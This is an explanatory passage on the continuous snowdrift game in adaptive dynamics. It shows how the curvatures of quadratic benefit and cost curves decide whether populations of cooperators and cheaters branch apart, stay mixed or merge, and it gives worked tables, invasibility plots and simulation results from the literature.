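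When everyone invests 0.6, a little extra investment adds 2.64 per unit to both benefit and cost. If everyone moves up to 0.7, the cost of extra investment falls to 2.32 per unit and the benefit to 2.08, so players who cut back do better and investment returns towards 0.6. If a single player moves up to 0.7 while the rest stay at 0.6, the cost is again 2.32 but the benefit is 2.36, so this player gains by investing still more. A single player who drops to 0.5 faces a benefit of 2.92 and a cost of 2.96, and so gains by investing still less.

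Evolutionary branching, the splitting of a uniform population into diverging high and low investors, therefore requires

2b2 < c2 < b2.

In a snowdrift game b2 is negative, so c2 must also be negative for branching to happen. Both curves have to level off, the cost curve more sharply than the benefit curve but less than twice as sharply. Branching therefore cannot happen if each further unit of investment costs as much as the last, or more.

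### Reading a pairwise invasibility plot

A pairwise invasibility plot, the standard diagram of adaptive dynamics, shows both tests. The horizontal axis is the residents' investment x, the vertical axis is the variant's investment y, and shading marks the points where f(x, y) is positive. Each vertical line corresponds to one resident investment, and the residents lie where it crosses the diagonal y = x. If the line is shaded just above the diagonal, slightly higher investments spread, and if it is shaded just below, slightly lower ones do.

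The simplest plots have no boundary except the diagonal. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations*, give two examples, for groups of five players on a network, with benefits and costs that rise linearly with investment. When the ratio of benefit to cost is 2, variants succeed only below the diagonal, so investment falls to zero. When the ratio is 5, they succeed only above it, so investment rises to the maximum.

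In the quadratic snowdrift game, a second straight line crosses the diagonal at x̂. In the branching example, this line is y = 13x − 7.2, which is almost vertical and crosses at x̂ = 0.6. The area just above the diagonal is shaded to the left of the crossing, and the area just below it is shaded to the right, so the population approaches 0.6 from both sides. The vertical line through 0.6 is shaded both above and below the crossing, so higher and lower investors can both invade. When x̂ is evolutionarily stable, the vertical line through it has no shading.

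Brännström and colleagues also describe how to find pairs of investments that can coexist, by flipping the plot over its diagonal and laying it on top of the original. Wherever the shading overlaps, each investment in the pair can invade the other. In the branching example, this is true of every pair with one investment below 0.6 and one above, even when each differs from 0.6 by only a thousandth.

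### The five outcomes

With quadratic curves, a uniform population can evolve in five ways. Doebeli and Hauert give a set of coefficients for each. The gradients and singular investments below follow from the formulas.

| Outcome | b2 | b1 | c2 | c1 | D(x) | x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching | −1.4 | 6 | −1.6 | 4.56 | 1.44 − 2.4x | 0.6 |
| Stable intermediate investment | −1.5 | 7 | −1 | 4.6 | 2.4 − 4x | 0.6 |
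| Repelling point | −0.5 | 3.4 | −1.5 | 4 | x − 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Decline to zero | −1.5 | 7 | −1 | 8 | −1 − 4x | None between 0 and 1 |
| Rise to full investment | −1.5 | 7 | −1 | 2 | 5 − 4x | None between 0 and 1 |

The simulations of each game had 10,000 players and ran for 15,000 to 40,000 generations. On average, one offspring in a hundred mutated, and the mutations had a standard deviation of 0.005. A population that starts at zero investment therefore needs about 120 steps of typical size to reach 0.6.

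Sasaki and Okada reused the updating rule of the 2004 simulations. The computer picks two players at random and gives each a payoff from one game. If the first player has the lower payoff, it copies the other's investment with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. Its investment may then mutate.

These simulations relax some of the assumptions behind the formulas. With 10,000 players and one mutation per hundred offspring, about a hundred variants appear in every generation, so the population is never exactly uniform and new variants arise before earlier ones have taken over or died out. The simulated populations still evolved as the formulas predict.

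In the branching game, investment converged on 0.6 and the population then split into two groups. *Consequences of fluctuating group size for the evolution of cooperation* (2010) summarises the 2004 finding as a gradual build-up of cooperation, after which cheaters sometimes emerge while the remaining cooperators become even more cooperative. In the game with a stable intermediate investment, the population also converged on 0.6 but stayed there. In this game b2 − c2 is −0.5, so a player who invests any other amount does worse than the residents.

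Neither the stable investment nor the branching point gives the population its highest average payoff. Hauert's (2004) tutorial on the branching game, *The origin of cooperators and defectors*, marks the branching point and the investment with the highest average payoff on a graph, and they are far apart. If everyone invests x in this game, the average payoff is 7.44x − 4x², which peaks at x = 0.93. Investment stops rising at 0.6 because a player who invests more bears the whole cost of the increase but receives only part of its benefit.

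A population that starts below the repelling point of 0.6 evolves to zero investment, and one that starts above it evolves to 1. This happens even though the payoffs for full cooperation and full cheating, T = 2.9, R = 2.3, S = 0.4 and P = 0, form an ordinary snowdrift game. Among players who invest nothing, a full cooperator would earn 0.4 while the others earn 0. But a player who invests y has invasion fitness y² − 0.6y, which is negative for any y between 0 and 0.6. The population therefore stays at zero when investments change in small steps, although a mutant with a much larger investment could invade.

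The last two games have the same coefficients as the stable one except for c1, the cost per unit of investment when investment is near zero. At c1 = 8, this cost is so high that players always do better by investing less, and investment disappears as it does in the continuous prisoner's dilemma. At c1 = 2, players always do better by investing more. Biologists call this by-product mutualism, because players help others only as a side effect of helping themselves. Intermediate investments occur when c1 is between 3 and 7.

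The same classification shows what happens to the drivers in the earlier example, where b2 = −0.3 and b1 = 1.3. Every row below fits their payoff matrix, so the two-strategy game predicts one third cooperators in each.

| c2 | c1 | D(x) | x̂ | Outcome from a uniform start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 − 2x | 0.45 | Everyone invests 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 − 1.2x | 0.42 | Everyone invests 0.42 |
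| −0.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 − 0.4x | 0.25 | Branching at 0.25 |
| −0.6 | 1.4 | −0.1 | None | Decline to zero |
| −0.75 | 1.55 | 0.3x − 0.25 | 0.83 | Zero or 1, depending on the start |

If drivers tire as they dig, the population evolves to share the work equally. If much of the effort goes into getting started, as in the row with c2 = −0.4, the population splits into cooperators and cheaters. If getting started takes even more effort, nobody ends up digging unless the population begins with a high investment.

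### After the split

Once a population has branched, a new variant meets two kinds of resident. Call the higher investment x1 and the lower one x2. Their shares adjust until both earn the same, as in the classical mixture. Averaging over the two kinds of partner does not change the curvature of the benefit curve, so the variant's payoff is still quadratic in y, with b2 − c2 multiplying y². Its advantage over the residents must also be zero when y equals x1 or x2, since it is then identical to one of them. Only one quadratic satisfies these conditions:

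advantage = (b2 − c2)(y − x1)(y − x2).

When b2 is greater than c2, a variant does better than the residents if it invests more than the high investors or less than the low investors, and worse if it invests an amount between the two. Suppose the branches in Doebeli and Hauert's game have reached 0.4 and 0.8, where half the players belong to each. A variant at 0.85 or 0.35 gains 0.0045 over the residents, whereas a variant at 0.6, the investment on which everyone converged earlier, loses 0.008.

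Under this formula, the branches cannot stop before they reach the ends of the range, because slightly more extreme variants always have an advantage. This advantage also gets steeper as the branches separate, so selection pushes them apart more and more strongly. They stop at 1 and 0 only because these are the largest and smallest possible investments. With quadratic curves, the population therefore splits into exactly the cooperators and cheaters of the classical game. For these coefficients, T = 4.6, R = 3.44, S = 1.64 and P = 0, so about 59% of the population end up as cooperators.

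This mixture is evolutionarily stable because every other possible variant lies between the two branches and does worse than both. Its stability depends on b2 being greater than c2, which may not hold for the curves of a population that starts as a mixture.

Hauert stresses that the split requires neither separation in space nor a tendency for similar players to meet. It assumes that offspring closely resemble a single parent, or that each player copies one other player. In a species that reproduces sexually, high and low investors could mate and produce intermediate offspring. Brännström and colleagues note that the population can still split if individuals are choosy enough about their mates, but that biologists dispute how often this happens in nature.

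### The tragedy of the commune

Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback called this outcome the "tragedy of the commune", a reference to the "tragedy of the commons" that Hardin described in 1968. As Doebeli and Hauert use the terms, cooperation in a commons benefits only others, and selection eliminates it. In a commune, everyone contributes to a common good and benefits from their own contribution. Selection can still produce a population in which some do nearly all the work and others do little or nothing, rather than one in which everyone contributes equally.

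"Tragedy" is a strong word for this, because the cooperators and cheaters in the final mixture earn the same average payoff, as in any such mixture, despite differing greatly in effort. In the game above, that payoff is about 2.69. Doebeli and Hauert expect that among people these unequal contributions could lead to conflicts over fairness. They also suggest a more favourable interpretation, that branching models how division of labour begins, perhaps including among the cells of the first multicellular organisms. However, the game has only one task, so its players can specialise only in doing the work or in leaving it to others.

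## Can small changes undo an established mixture?

Small changes can undo a mixture of cooperators and cheaters, even one whose shares return to n̂ after every disturbance. In 2015, Sasaki and Okada showed that the outcome depends on which of the two curvatures is larger. If b2 is greater than c2, players who invest intermediate amounts fail and the mixture lasts. If b2 is less than c2, they succeed, and the cooperators and cheaters evolve towards a single investment. Sasaki and Okada call this evolutionary merging.

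### A rare player in the mixture

Suppose a population has settled at n̂, so that a share n̂ of its members invest 1 and the rest invest 0. A rare player who invests y meets a cooperator with probability n̂ and a cheater with probability 1 − n̂. Its average payoff is

W(y) = n̂·B(1 + y) + (1 − n̂)·B(y) − C(y).

The formula for a variant's advantage after branching applies here too, because it holds for any two investments that coexist at equal payoffs. With investments of 1 and 0, and with W̄ as the population average, it becomes

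W(y) − W̄ = −(b2 − c2)·y(1 − y).

Since y(1 − y) is positive for every y between 0 and 1, the sign of b2 − c2 determines whether intermediate investors earn more or less than the average. When b2 is greater than c2, the payoff curve dips between its two ends, and they all earn less. When b2 is less than c2, the curve rises between its ends, and they all earn more. If the two are equal, the curve is flat, as in the game where players randomise.

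This result holds for mutations of any size, whereas most results in adaptive dynamics hold only for small ones. If a cooperator who cuts investment to 0.995 does better than the residents, so does one who cuts it to 0.5. The size of the change affects only how large the advantage is, and the advantage peaks at (c2 − b2)/4 for a player who invests one half.

In a snowdrift game, b2 is negative, so the mixture lasts only if c2 is even more negative. If each additional unit of effort costs at least as much as the last, every intermediate investor can invade the mixture.

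### Why doing part of the work can pay

The coin-tosser from the probabilistic game helps to explain the formula. This player invests 1 with probability y and 0 otherwise, and earns W̄ in the mixture because each action earns W̄. A player who always invests y has the same average investment, so any difference in payoff must come from the curvature of benefit and cost.

The steady player's average benefit is higher by −b2·y(1 − y) because the coin-tosser sometimes adds a full effort to a cooperator's, where further work is worth least, and sometimes does nothing when paired with a cheater, where work would have been worth most. Steady effort also saves c2·y(1 − y) in average cost if c2 is positive and adds to the cost if c2 is negative.

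The following table shows what a driver in the worked example, where b2 = −0.3, gains by always clearing half the drift.

| c2 | Extra benefit | Saving on cost | Advantage over W̄ | Fate of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.075 | 0.1 | 0.175 | Merges |
| 0 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.075 | Merges |
| −0.4 | 0.075 | −0.1 | −0.025 | Lasts |

The extra benefit is the same in every row. In the last row, a driver who stops halfway has already borne most of the cost, and only this high early cost prevents half-workers from invading.

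### How the two types approach each other

Once players who invest 0.995 have spread at the expense of full cooperators, the population consists of a slightly different pair. With x1 as the higher investment and x2 as the lower, a variant's advantage is now

W(y) − W̄ = (b2 − c2)(y − x1)(y − x2).

If b2 is less than c2, a new variant does better than average when its investment is between the two established investments, x1 and x2, and worse when it is outside them. Once 0.995 has replaced 1, a player who still invests 1 is outside the range and does worse than average, so the old investment cannot return. The next successful variant invests between 0 and 0.995, and the one after that falls within a still narrower range.

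To find the direction in which each type evolves, take the slope of the payoff curve at its own investment. The slope is (b2 − c2)(x1 − x2) at x1 and exactly the opposite at x2. Sasaki and Okada multiply each slope by a positive number for the supply of mutations, which gives

dx1/dt = m1(b2 − c2)(x1 − x2),

dx2/dt = −m2(b2 − c2)(x1 − x2).

The numbers m1 and m2 are proportional to the shares of the two types, because a common type produces more variants than a rare one. When b2 is greater than c2, x1 rises and x2 falls, as happens after branching. When b2 is less than c2, both changes reverse and the types move toward each other. The gap between them changes in proportion to its own size, so merging slows as it shrinks.

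Part of this was already known from a more general theory. In *Evolutionarily singular strategies and the adaptive growth and branching of the evolutionary tree*, Geritz and colleagues (1998) studied pairs of strategies close to a singular strategy, without assuming any particular game. If the singular strategy is both convergence stable and evolutionarily stable, only variants between the two residents can invade, and the pair eventually disappears. They reason that when the whole population plays the singular strategy, a graph of a variant's fitness is a hump that peaks at zero. Replacing that population with two strategies, one on either side of the singular strategy, changes the hump only slightly. But each resident has no advantage over itself, so the curve must cross zero at both residents and peak above zero between them.

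The argument requires the two residents to be close together, and full cooperators and full cheaters are not. But with quadratic curves, the hump keeps its shape however far apart the residents are, so the same conclusion holds for the classical mixture.

### When one type dies out first

The two types do not always meet in the middle. When b2 is less than c2, some pairs on opposite sides of x̂ cannot coexist, and the population may reach such a pair while the two types are still far apart. The formula for invasion fitness gives the limit. Both types persist only if the one further from x̂ is less than

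(c2 − 3b2)/(c2 − b2)

times as far away as the other. Beyond that, the type further from x̂ dies out.

The drivers who tire as they dig (c2 = 0.4) show how this can happen. For them x̂ is 0.45 and the limit is about 1.86. Cooperators start 0.55 away from x̂ and cheaters 0.45 away, well within the limit. But cooperators make up only a third of the population and supply a third of the new variants, so at first their investment falls half as fast as the cheaters' investment rises. As the cheaters get closer to x̂, the cooperators become rarer, and their investment falls even more slowly. According to the two equations, the cooperators die out when they still invest about 0.95 and the former cheaters invest about 0.18.

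Everyone left is then a descendant or imitator of cheaters, but their investment goes on rising to 0.45. As Sasaki and Okada point out, the loss of one type does not affect the final outcome, because a uniform population on either side of x̂ evolves towards it. A snowdrift game with b2 less than c2 always has such an x̂ between 0 and 1. The selection gradients at the two ends of the range are

D(0) = (S − P) + (c2 − b2),

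D(1) = (R − T) − (c2 − b2).

S − P is positive and R − T is negative, so investment increases from 0 and decreases from 1. The gradient must therefore cross zero from positive to negative somewhere in between.

### Why the merged population stays merged

When b2 is less than c2 and everyone invests x̂, no variant can invade, because f(x̂, y) = (b2 − c2)(y − x̂)² is negative for every other investment y. The disadvantage grows with the distance from x̂, so full cooperators and full cheaters do worse than players who differ only slightly.

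The merged state also withstands the arrival of many cooperators and cheaters at once, provided that some players at x̂ remain. Let x̄ be the average investment in a population and V the variance of its members' investments. A player who invests x̂ then has an advantage over the population average of

W(x̂) − W̄ = (c2 − 3b2)(x̄ − x̂)² + (c2 − b2)V.

Both coefficients are positive when b2 is negative and less than c2. A player who invests x̂ therefore does better than average in every population except one where everybody already invests x̂. If a single large mutation produced this player in the original mixture, its strategy would spread and displace both cooperators and cheaters.

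These calculations assume an infinite population. In a finite one, a variant that does badly while rare can become common by luck and may then do well. Molina and Earn (2021), in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, found games in which selection opposes a variant's invasion but favours its takeover. Selection favours takeover when a single player with the variant has more than a 1/N chance of eventually replacing a population of N, which is the chance for a variant with no advantage or disadvantage. One of their examples has groups of five in a population of 200.

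Molina and Earn also give a condition that rules this out for small variants in sufficiently large populations, regardless of how successful players multiply. For two players with quadratic curves, the condition is 3b2 < c2. A merging snowdrift game always meets it, because b2 is negative and already below c2, so 3b2 is lower still. Their counterexamples have b2 = 1, which is impossible with snowdrift payoffs. A finite population settles at a slightly different investment, but in the merging game that Sasaki and Okada simulated with 10,000 players, the difference is less than 0.0001 by Molina and Earn's formula.

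### Two simulated populations

Sasaki and Okada ran two simulations, one starting with the classical mixture and the other with nobody investing anything. Both had 10,000 players and the same mutation settings as the 2004 simulations. The payoffs, n̂, and x̂ in the table follow from the coefficients.

| | Merging | Branching |
|---|---|---|
| b2, b1 | −1.7, 7 | −1.4, 6 |
| c2, c1 | −1, 4.6 | −1.6, 4.8 |
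| b2 − c2 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| T, R, S, P | 5.3, 3.6, 1.7, 0 | 4.6, 3.2, 1.4, 0 |
| n̂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x̂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Start | Half invest 1, half invest 0 | Everyone invests 0 |
| Result | One group with an intermediate investment | Two groups, moving towards 0 and 1 |

Both populations behaved as the formulas predict. In the merging run, a typical mutation changed investment by about 0.005, so each type needed roughly a hundred such steps to reach the middle.

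The cost curve levels off in both games, so merging does not require each additional unit of effort to cost more than the last. In the merging game, investing 0.5 costs 2.05, which is 0.25 more than half the full cost of 3.6. Among the initial cooperators and cheaters, a player who invests 0.5 loses that 0.25 but gains 0.425 from the curved benefit, and so comes out 0.175 ahead. In the branching game, the same player in a mixture of full cooperators and cheaters would gain 0.35 and lose 0.4, and so end up 0.05 behind.

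The merging run is unusually balanced. Because n̂ and x̂ both equal 0.5, the two types start out equally common and equally far from the point where they merge, so neither has an initial advantage. In less symmetrical games, such as the one with the tiring drivers, one type can disappear much earlier.

Sasaki and Okada compare merging with "speciation in reverse". Separate kinds of whitefish in large European lakes lost their distinctness after nutrients enriched the water. In the snowdrift game, a richer environment could have a similar effect by raising S − P, the gain from cooperating with a cheater. If S − P in the branching game rises from 1.4 to 2 while T − R and the cost curve stay the same, b2 falls to −1.7, below the c2 of −1.6, and an established mixture merges. The whitefish are only an analogy, since the model doesn't include lakes or mating.

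### Why the replicator equation gave no warning

Hingu, Rao and Shaiju (2016) point out in *Evolutionary Stability of Polymorphic Population States in Continuous Games* that the replicator equation can change the frequencies only of strategies that are present at the start. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* therefore classifies it as "non-innovative".

Both mixtures return to n̂ when their shares shift, and the one that later merges recovers more strongly. The strength of the recovery depends only on b2, because the coefficient of n in the square bracket of the replicator equation is 2b2. The bracket is 1.7 − 3.4n for the merging game and 1.4 − 2.8n for the branching game. A benefit curve that levels off more sharply gives each type a bigger advantage when it is rare, but it also increases the advantage of intermediate investors over both types.

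An observer also cannot tell from the shares of the two types that merging has begun. As the investments change, the shares adjust so that both types earn the same, and they still return to equilibrium after a small shift. Someone counting high and low investors could see a stable mixture for as long as both types survived. The replicator equation would predict that the mixture collapses if the modeller added a third strategy that invests 0.5.

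A mixture with b2 greater than c2, by contrast, can recover even when intermediate investors arrive at the same time as the shares shift. Hingu and colleagues proved that a mixture of finitely many strategies recovers from small disturbances if it is "strongly uninvadable". This means that members of the original mixture would earn more, on average, in any slightly disturbed population than that population's own members do. In the quadratic snowdrift game, the difference is

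(b2 − c2)·A − 2b2(x̄ − n̂)²,

where A is the average of x(1 − x) in the disturbed population. With b2 negative and greater than c2, neither term can be negative, and both are zero only in the original mixture.

Hingu and colleagues measure a disturbance by how many players change strategy, whatever the size of each change. A slight drop in every cooperator's investment therefore counts as a large disturbance, which their theorem does not cover. The equations for x1 and x2 cover this case, and under them the cooperators' investment returns to 1 when b2 is greater than c2.

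## Which payoffs and costs make the mixture robust?

A mixture of cooperators and cheaters withstands intermediate investors when b2 is greater than c2. Two differences between the four payoffs are enough to show which snowdrift games meet this condition. The first, d1 = S − P, is what a player gains by cooperating with a cheater, and is positive in a snowdrift game. The second, d2 = R − T, is what a player gains by cooperating with a cooperator, and is negative.

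### A map of the payoffs

Since b2 = (d2 − d1)/2, the condition b2 > c2 becomes

d1 − d2 < −2c2.

The left side equals (S − P) + (T − R), the sum of the advantages that cooperators and cheaters each have when they are rare. Since c2 has to be negative for the mixture to hold, the condition reads

d1 − d2 < 2|c2|.

On a plane with d1 on the horizontal axis and d2 on the vertical axis, snowdrift games fill the quadrant where d1 is positive and d2 is negative. The line d1 − d2 = 2|c2| cuts off a triangle in this quadrant with corners at (0, 0), (2|c2|, 0) and (0, −2|c2|). The mixture persists inside this triangle but merges into a single strategy outside it. The triangle shrinks as the cost curve straightens and disappears when costs are linear or accelerating.

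A mixture of cooperators and cheaters can therefore resist intermediate investors only if both types' advantages from being rare are small compared with the curvature of the cost. For a given cost curve, the most robust mixtures are closest to the origin, where these advantages are smallest.

With quadratic costs, doing half the work costs |c2|/4 more than half the cost of doing all of it. Equivalently, the mixture holds if this excess is greater than (d1 − d2)/8. For the drivers with b = 1 and c = 0.8, d1 is 0.2 and d2 is −0.4, so the excess must be greater than 0.075.

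Sasaki and Okada drew this map for one accelerating and one decelerating cost curve, using coordinates they credit to a 2007 paper by Tanimoto and Sagara. Their caption swaps d1 and d2, but the axis labels are correct, with S − P running across and R − T running down.

### Where small steps produce the mixture

A mixture that holds once it exists need not be one that a uniform population would evolve into. For a population to branch, investment must rise from 0 and fall from 1, so the selection gradient D(x) must be positive at 0 and negative at 1. In terms of d1 and d2, with c2 negative, these gradients are

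D(0) = (3d1 − d2)/2 − |c2|,

D(1) = (3d2 − d1)/2 + |c2|.

Branching therefore requires 3d1 − d2 > 2|c2| and d1 − 3d2 > 2|c2|, as well as the condition for the mixture to hold. The boundaries of these two conditions cross at (|c2|/2, −|c2|/2). From there, the first runs to (0, −2|c2|) and the second to (2|c2|, 0). Together with the diagonal line, they enclose a smaller triangle along the outer edge of the large one.

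The large triangle has two sides of length 2|c2| that meet at a right angle, so its area is 2c2². The smaller triangle has the same longest side but only half the height, so its area is c2². So a uniform population branches in exactly half of the area where the mixture holds.

The other half consists of three regions of equal area. Investment rises to 1 near the d1 axis, where cheating a cooperator gains little, and falls to 0 near the d2 axis, where cooperating with a cheater gains little. Near the origin, it goes to 0 or 1 depending on its starting value.

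Sasaki and Okada chose one sample game for each outcome, all with the same cost curve (c1 = 4.6 and c2 = −1). The mixture holds in this family when d1 − d2 is below 2.

| S − P | R − T | d1 − d2 | Cooperators in the mixture | Uniform population | Existing mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 50% | Goes to 0 or 1, from either side of 0.5 | Holds |
| 0.7 | −0.3 | 1.0 | 70% | Rises to 1 | Holds |
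| 0.3 | −0.7 | 1.0 | 30% | Falls to 0 | Holds |
| 0.7 | −0.7 | 1.4 | 50% | Branches at 0.5 | Holds |
| 1.7 | −1.7 | 3.4 | 50% | Settles at 0.5 | Merges |

Three of these games have a mixture with equal numbers of cooperators and cheaters, yet each has a different outcome. The cost curve alone doesn't determine the outcome either, because it is the same in every row. According to EvoLudo, the general shapes of the two curves rule out some outcomes, but predicting the actual one takes a detailed analysis of their slopes and curvatures.

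### One matrix with every possible cost curve

The drivers' payoffs stay at the point (0.2, −0.4) on the map, while c2 changes the size of the triangles around it. As before, c1 = 0.8 − c2, and c2 can take any value between −0.8 and 0.8.

| c2 | Cost of half the work | Existing mixture | Uniform population |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 to 0.8 | 0.475 down to 0.2 | Merges | Settles at an intermediate investment |
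| −0.5 to −0.3 | 0.525 down to 0.475 | Holds | Branches |
| −0.7 to −0.5 | 0.575 down to 0.525 | Holds | Falls to 0 |
| −0.8 to −0.7 | 0.6 down to 0.575 | Holds | Goes to 0 or 1, depending on the start |

The boundary is at b2 = −0.3, where the outer edge of the large triangle passes through the drivers' point on the map. At that value, half the work costs 0.475, or 59% of the cost of the whole job. The mixture holds if half the work costs more than that.

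Among drivers who do nothing, a little digging has a benefit of b1 = 1.3 and a cost of c1 = 0.8 − c2 per unit of effort. The boundary is at c2 = −0.5 because the two are equal there. When c2 is lower, the cost exceeds the benefit, so a population of cheaters cannot begin to cooperate in small steps.

At the boundary, c2 = −0.7, the last bit of effort costs a driver as much as it brings when everyone digs fully. That effort adds a benefit of only 0.1 per unit, because the road is already nearly as clear as it will get, and it costs c1 + 2c2 = 0.8 + c2 per unit. When c2 is lower, the cost is less than the benefit, so full cooperators do worse if they cut back slightly.

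The singular investment x̂ changes with c2. When c2 is −0.3, x̂ is a branching point at 1/3, which equals the share of cooperators in the mixture. The branching point moves down to 0 as c2 falls to −0.5. Below −0.7, x̂ is a repelling point, which moves from 1 down to 0.75 as c2 falls to −0.8. Even when c2 is −0.8, investment rises only in populations that start above three quarters of full effort.

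When c2 is exactly −0.5 or −0.7, the gradient is zero at one end of the range, so the squared term in the invasion fitness determines what happens there. At −0.5, investment falls to 0, but a variant that invests y then has an advantage of 0.2y² and can invade. At −0.7, investment falls from any start below 1, and players who invest slightly less than full cooperators can invade them.

### Mixtures that need a large mutation

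When c2 is below −0.5, the drivers' mixture can withstand every intermediate investor, yet a population of cheaters never reaches it in small steps. A large mutation can start it. In a population where nobody invests, a variant that invests y has an invasion fitness of

f(0, y) = D(0)·y + (b2 − c2)·y².

If D(0) is negative, the first term is negative for any investment, but the second grows faster and outweighs it once y is large enough. When c2 is −0.6, for example, the formula gives −0.1y + 0.3y², which is positive only if y is above 1/3. Investing 0.1 is a losing strategy because the player bears the high cost of the first bit of digging and stops before further digging becomes less costly.

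A jump to 1/3 would be 67 times the standard deviation of mutations in the branching and merging simulations, so it would practically never happen there. But a full cooperator among cheaters always has an advantage, since f(0, 1) is S − P, which is positive.

A mutation that produces a partial cooperator can be enough. Suppose c2 is −0.6 and a variant invests 0.5. It spreads until it makes up a sixth of the population, at which point it does as well as the cheaters. Evolution can then proceed in small steps, because any variant that invests more than 0.5 has an advantage. The high investors' investment evolves to 1, and their share of the population grows from a sixth to a third.

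A mutation that lowers investment can start the mixture in a population of full cooperators. When c2 is −0.75, such a population resists variants that invest slightly less, but a variant that invests less than about 0.89 can invade. A full cheater can always invade because its advantage, T − R, is positive.

Mutations this large are plausible. Fujita, Aoki and Kawaguchi (2014), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Nitrogen Fixation in the Legume–Rhizobia Symbiosis*, modelled bacteria that live in legume roots and supply the plant with nitrogen. They point out that a defect in a single gene can stop a bacterium from fixing any nitrogen. Their model is a continuous snowdrift game among several bacteria on one plant, except that it multiplies the effects of benefit and cost instead of subtracting the cost from the benefit.

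In one simulation by Fujita and colleagues, the bacteria evolved full nitrogen fixation through small mutations. The researchers then switched on mutations that abolish fixation, and later switched them off again. With a cost parameter of 0.28, the resulting cheaters persisted alongside the cooperators, but with 0.26 they disappeared as soon as the mutations stopped. A steady supply of mutants can therefore keep cheaters in a population where they would otherwise die out, so their presence alone is not evidence of a lasting mixture.

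Fujita and colleagues also tested whether cooperators need the cheaters by removing all the cheaters from established mixtures. In some cases the remaining bacteria continued to fix nitrogen, and in others they lost the ability.

The drivers' game shows the same contrast if every cheater is removed from the mixture and only small mutations follow. When c2 is −0.75, the remaining cooperators keep investing fully. When c2 is −0.4, their investment declines to 0.25 and the population splits again. When c2 is −0.6, their investment declines to 0 and stays there, so removing the cheaters destroys cooperation. The decline begins because full cooperators who meet only each other gain by digging a little less. A mixture can therefore be robust against investors at every intermediate level but not against the loss of one of its types.

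### When costs level off

The mixture's robustness depends on whether the last part of a contribution costs less than the first, and how much less. Start-up costs, such as finding boots and a shovel, make the first part cost more. Later effort can also cost less if a player gets better at the task while doing it. Fatigue has the opposite effect, as does giving up something that becomes more valuable as it runs out, such as food or sleep.

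Many tasks have both decelerating and accelerating costs. According to a microeconomics textbook from Macmillan, a firm's marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, commonly falls at first and then rises. If a player has such a cost curve and a full contribution ends while marginal cost is still falling, the player's costs decelerate throughout. If a full contribution continues to the point of exhaustion, costs decelerate and then accelerate, so no single value of c2 describes the curve.

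A more general version of the test covers these cases by keeping the quadratic benefit but allowing any cost curve. An intermediate investor fails if the cost of investing y exceeds a proportional share of the full cost, y·C(1), by more than −b2·y(1 − y). For the drivers, this threshold is 0.3·y(1 − y), so the mixture can keep out every intermediate investor only if the first bit of digging costs at least 1.1 per unit and the last bit at most 0.5. If a driver tires badly near the end, the last bit could cost more than 0.5 per unit even when the start-up cost is high, and players who stop slightly early would then invade.

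A literal start-up cost is also less protective than it may seem. Suppose a driver pays a fixed amount F to get ready and a constant rate after that, with a total of 0.8 for the whole job. In the mixture, a driver who does a fraction y of the work has an advantage of

(1 − y)(0.3y − F).

If F is 0.2, a driver who does half the work loses 0.025, but one who does nine tenths of it gains 0.007. The second driver has already made the effort to get ready and skips only the last part of the work, where effort is worth least. F must be at least 0.3 for all intermediate investors to fail. If we tested the mixture only against drivers who do half the work, 0.15 would seem to be enough.

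A start-up cost protects the mixture when every contributor has to bear it again. Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira describe a different form of collective action, in which a critical mass of people bears the start-up costs and so induces others to join. They find this most likely when each further contribution produces more than the last. A cost that the first contributors bear for the whole group makes the benefit curve accelerate, and an accelerating quadratic benefit is impossible in a snowdrift game.

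Costs that level off can also split populations in models unrelated to cooperation. In *The Evolution of the Age of Onset of Resistance to Infectious Disease*, becoming resistant to a disease earlier in life carries a cost for hosts. When this cost decelerates, the population may split into hosts that become resistant almost at birth and hosts that hardly ever do. This split requires strong deceleration if the cost applies throughout life, but weak deceleration if it applies only before hosts become resistant. The curvature needed for a population to split therefore varies between models.

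### Why a better reward for lone cooperators can end the mixture

Raising S − P makes cooperating with a cheater more worthwhile and increases the share of cooperators, but it doesn't necessarily make the mixture more robust. It also moves the game to the right on the map, and if the cost curve stays the same, the game can cross the diagonal line into the region where mixtures merge.

In the original snowdrift payoffs that Doebeli and Hauert use, S − P is b − c and R − T is −c/2. Raising b, the value of getting home, therefore raises S − P and leaves R − T unchanged. In the following table, c stays at 0.8 and c2 at −0.35, so the mixture holds while d1 − d2 is below 0.7.

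| Value of getting home, b | S − P | d1 − d2 | Cooperators in the mixture | Existing mixture | Uniform population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 11% | Holds | Falls to 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 33% | Holds | Branches at 0.30 |
| 1.15 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 47% | Merges | Settles at 0.47 |

Raising b up to 1.1 helps the mixture form, because it lets a population of cheaters start investing in small steps. Beyond that, a higher b hinders the mixture. The first full contribution to a pair is worth b and the second always adds 0.4, so raising b widens the gap between them and bends the benefit curve more sharply. Eventually, half-workers gain more from the bend than they lose to the surcharge.

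Raising T − R by the same amount would move the game across the same line. Multiplying every benefit and cost by the same number would not, because b2 and c2 would keep the same ratio. Sasaki and Okada expect a richer environment to cause merging, but this therefore happens only if benefits become more curved relative to costs. An environment that also raised the cost of starting work could leave the mixture intact.

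### Is merging "more likely"?

Sasaki and Okada conclude that the continuous snowdrift game is "more likely" to merge cooperators and cheaters than to keep them apart. They base this on the sizes of the regions on the map. When costs accelerate, merging occurs throughout the snowdrift quarter. When costs decelerate, the mixture persists only in the triangle.

Areas can be compared only within an outer boundary, because the snowdrift quarter extends without limit and any triangle is negligible by comparison. Their requirement that the benefit keep rising up to a total investment of 2 sets this boundary, because it means d1 − 3d2 must be less than 2C(1). On their map with c1 = 4.6 and c2 = −1, the mixture then holds in 23% of the permitted area and merges in 77%. Branching occupies about 12%.

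These proportions change considerably with the cost curve. With the costs used in their own branching simulation (c1 = 4.8 and c2 = −1.6), the mixture holds and the two types stay apart in 62.5% of the permitted area. The mixture holds in more than half of the area when |c2| exceeds about 42% of the cost of a full contribution.

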